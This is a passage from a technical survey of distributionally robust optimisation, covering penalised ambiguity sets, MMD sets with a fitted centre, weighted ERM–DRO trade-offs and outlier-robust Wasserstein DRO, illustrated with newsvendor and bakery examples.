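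$$\max_{q\ge0}\ \min_{P}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_P\big[\text{profit}(q,z)\big]+\lambda\,c(P,\mathcal P)\Big\},$$

where $c(P,\mathcal P)$ is the lowest transport cost between $P$ and a member of the set. If the optimal value is $J$, the expected profit under any distribution $Q$ is at least $J-\lambda\,c(Q,\mathcal P)$. A finite transport cost to the set takes the place of containment, and the user must choose $\lambda$ in addition to the set.

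The role of $\lambda$ is clearest when the transport cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance. Suppose bread sells for 3 a loaf, so a missing customer lowers profit by at most 3. If $\lambda$ is 3 or more, considering distributions outside the set doesn't make the worst case any worse, and the problem reduces to ordinary DRO. The guarantee is then the shortfall inequality with $\lambda$ as the slope. With a lower $\lambda$, distributions outside the set can affect the worst case, which makes the order more cautious, but the guaranteed profit falls more slowly with distance from the set. If the set contains only the training distribution, the loss version of this objective is $g(\theta,\lambda)$ from the dual form, and the user chooses $\lambda$ directly instead of deriving it from a radius or a target.

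Penalizing departures from the set changes the decision in ways that enlarging the set might not. In Scarf's model, a higher selling price always justifies a larger order. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, a higher selling price can call for a smaller order. A plausible reason is that each missing customer costs more while the penalty rate $\lambda$ stays the same, so the worst case moves farther outside the set.

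They split the distance from $Q$ to the set into an estimation error, which vanishes as the sample grows, and the shift from $P_0$ to $Q$, which does not. The shift appears to matter in their data. They took a year of daily demand for a brand of drinking water and computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean from each month. The next month's average fell inside the interval in 2 of 11 cases. If demand were stable and independent, one would expect only about nine, because the next month's average has its own sampling error.

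### A sturdier centre for the set

When the nominal distribution comes from a wrong statistical model, such as a normal distribution for demand with two peaks, the set again needs a large radius. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, try to improve the centre. Their method reweights the training data at random, optionally mixing in prior guesses, and finds the member of the model family closest to the result in maximum mean discrepancy. It repeats this many times and averages the fitted distributions into a centre $\bar P_n$. The objective is

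$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,\bar P_n)\le r}\ R_P(\theta).$$

The guarantee still relies on containment, which holds with the desired probability if

$$r\ \ge\ C_n+\min_\beta\,\mathrm{MMD}(M_\beta,P_0).$$

Here $M_\beta$ is the model with parameter $\beta$, and $C_n$ is a known quantity of order $n^{-1/2}$. The user must also supply the second term, the distance from the true distribution to the best model in the family. An MMD ball around the raw sample has no such term, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the fitted centre on clean data.

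Contamination was the stronger reason for using the fitted centre $\bar P_n$, but the theory doesn't show an advantage there either. If a share $\delta$ of the training data comes from another source, the clean distribution lies within $4\delta+2C_n$ of $\bar P_n$. With a Gaussian kernel, contamination shifts the raw data distribution by at most $1.42\,\delta$, so, ignoring sampling error, the raw sample has the smaller bound on its distance from the clean distribution.

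The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In newsvendor problems with 20 observations, the new sets balanced the mean and variance of cost better than the alternatives when 10 or 20 per cent of the training data were contaminated and the test data were clean. In a five-asset portfolio problem, contamination did not change the new sets' results but worsened those of the other methods. Without contamination, earlier Bayesian sets did better on the newsvendor problem. When demand had two peaks and the model only one, the new sets beat the other Bayesian methods, but with five products an MMD ball around the raw sample gave a lower mean and variance of cost than the new sets did.

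### Weighing the sample against the worst case

The trade-off model of Tsang and Shehadeh is for users who partly trust their data. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{(1-w)\,R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)+w\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P(\theta)\Big\}.$$

The equivalent smaller set mentioned earlier consists of the mixtures $(1-w)\hat P_n+wP$ with $P$ in $\mathcal P$. For any $w$ below 1, each mixture puts positive probability on the training points, so the smaller set never contains a continuous $P_0$, even if $\mathcal P$ does.

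Tsang and Shehadeh aim for an accurate estimate of the lowest achievable loss instead of an upper bound. The ERM estimate is too low on average and the DRO estimate is usually too high. Because the optimal value changes continuously with $w$, they can prove under mild assumptions that some weight in between gives the right value on average. That weight depends on $P_0$, which the user doesn't know when choosing $w$. An estimate that is right on average is also too low for some samples. In the bakery, the χ²-ball of radius 1/3 gave a worst-case loss of 2 for baking 10 loaves. With $w=0.5$ the objective is 1.5, which is below the true loss of 2 if half of all days are in fact busy.

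### Outliers in the training sample

In a Wasserstein ball, even one bad record can be expensive. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 10 on one day out of 100, the recorded distribution moves 9.9 loaves from the correct one, and an ordinary ball needs a radius that large to undo the error. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, use a distance that can ignore a share $\delta$ of the data:

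$$W_1^\delta(\hat P_n,P)=\min_{P':\ \mathrm{TV}(P',\hat P_n)\le\delta}W_1(P',P).$$

At $\delta=0.01$ the typing error no longer counts. But now the worst-case distribution can also place 1 per cent of its probability anywhere, which would make many worst-case losses infinite. The objective therefore restricts it to a class $\mathcal G$ of distributions with limited spread:

$$\min_\theta\ \max\big\{R_P(\theta):\ P\in\mathcal G,\ W_1^\delta(\hat P_n,P)\le r\big\}.$$

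Ordinary containment gives way to two conditions. The true distribution must belong to $\mathcal G$ and must lie within $r$ of the sample once one disregards a share $\delta$ of the data. If $\mathcal G$ limits the variance to 1 in every direction and the best model's loss has slope $L$, the excess loss on clean data is at most a constant times

$$L\big(r+\sqrt{d\,\delta}\big).$$

The square root comes from the variance limit. In $d$ dimensions the average squared distance from the mean is at most $d$, so a share $\delta$ can lie at most $\sqrt{d/\delta}$ away and contributes at most $\delta\sqrt{d/\delta}=\sqrt{d\delta}$ to the transport. With ten dimensions and 1 per cent contamination this is 0.32, and collecting more data at the same contamination rate doesn't reduce it. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d\delta}$ rate in general. Assuming Gaussian-like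 tails lowers the 0.32 to about 0.04, again up to a constant. If the best model's loss depends on only a few linear combinations of the data, their number replaces $d$ under the square root. For a finite sample, however, the radius must also cover the distance between $P_0$ and a clean sample, which can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$.

To compute the solution, the method first estimates a rough centre $z_0$ with a trimmed mean. It then scores each data point by moving it to maximise the loss minus penalties for the distance moved and for the squared distance of the new position from $z_0$. An extreme outlier scores low because it must either stay far from $z_0$ or move a long way. The method drops the fraction $\delta$ of points with the lowest scores and averages the scores of the rest. DORO instead filters by loss alone.

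The user has to supply a radius for the small perturbations in the data, $\delta$, and a limit on the spread. Nietert and colleagues show that matching their bounds requires knowing the size of these perturbations and at least one of $\delta$ and the spread, up to constant factors. Upper limits on all three give a valid but looser guarantee. Overstating $\delta$ tenfold makes the contamination term about three times as large.
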